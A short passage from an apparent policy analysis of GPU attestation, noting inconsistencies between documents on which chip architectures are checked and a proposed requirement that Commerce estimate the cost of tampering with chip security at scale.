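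The technical documents are not entirely consistent either. *GPU Claims* says the architecture check accepts Ampere and Hopper GPUs, whereas Fleet Intelligence attests only the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin. *GPU Claims* may be out of date, but it is unclear which of its listed checks apply to the newest chips.

The public documents also don't show what it would cost to extract keys from thousands of GPUs. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to estimate the cost of tampering with chip security mechanisms "at-scale". The first estimate would be due two years after the Act became law, and Commerce could put it in a classified annex.
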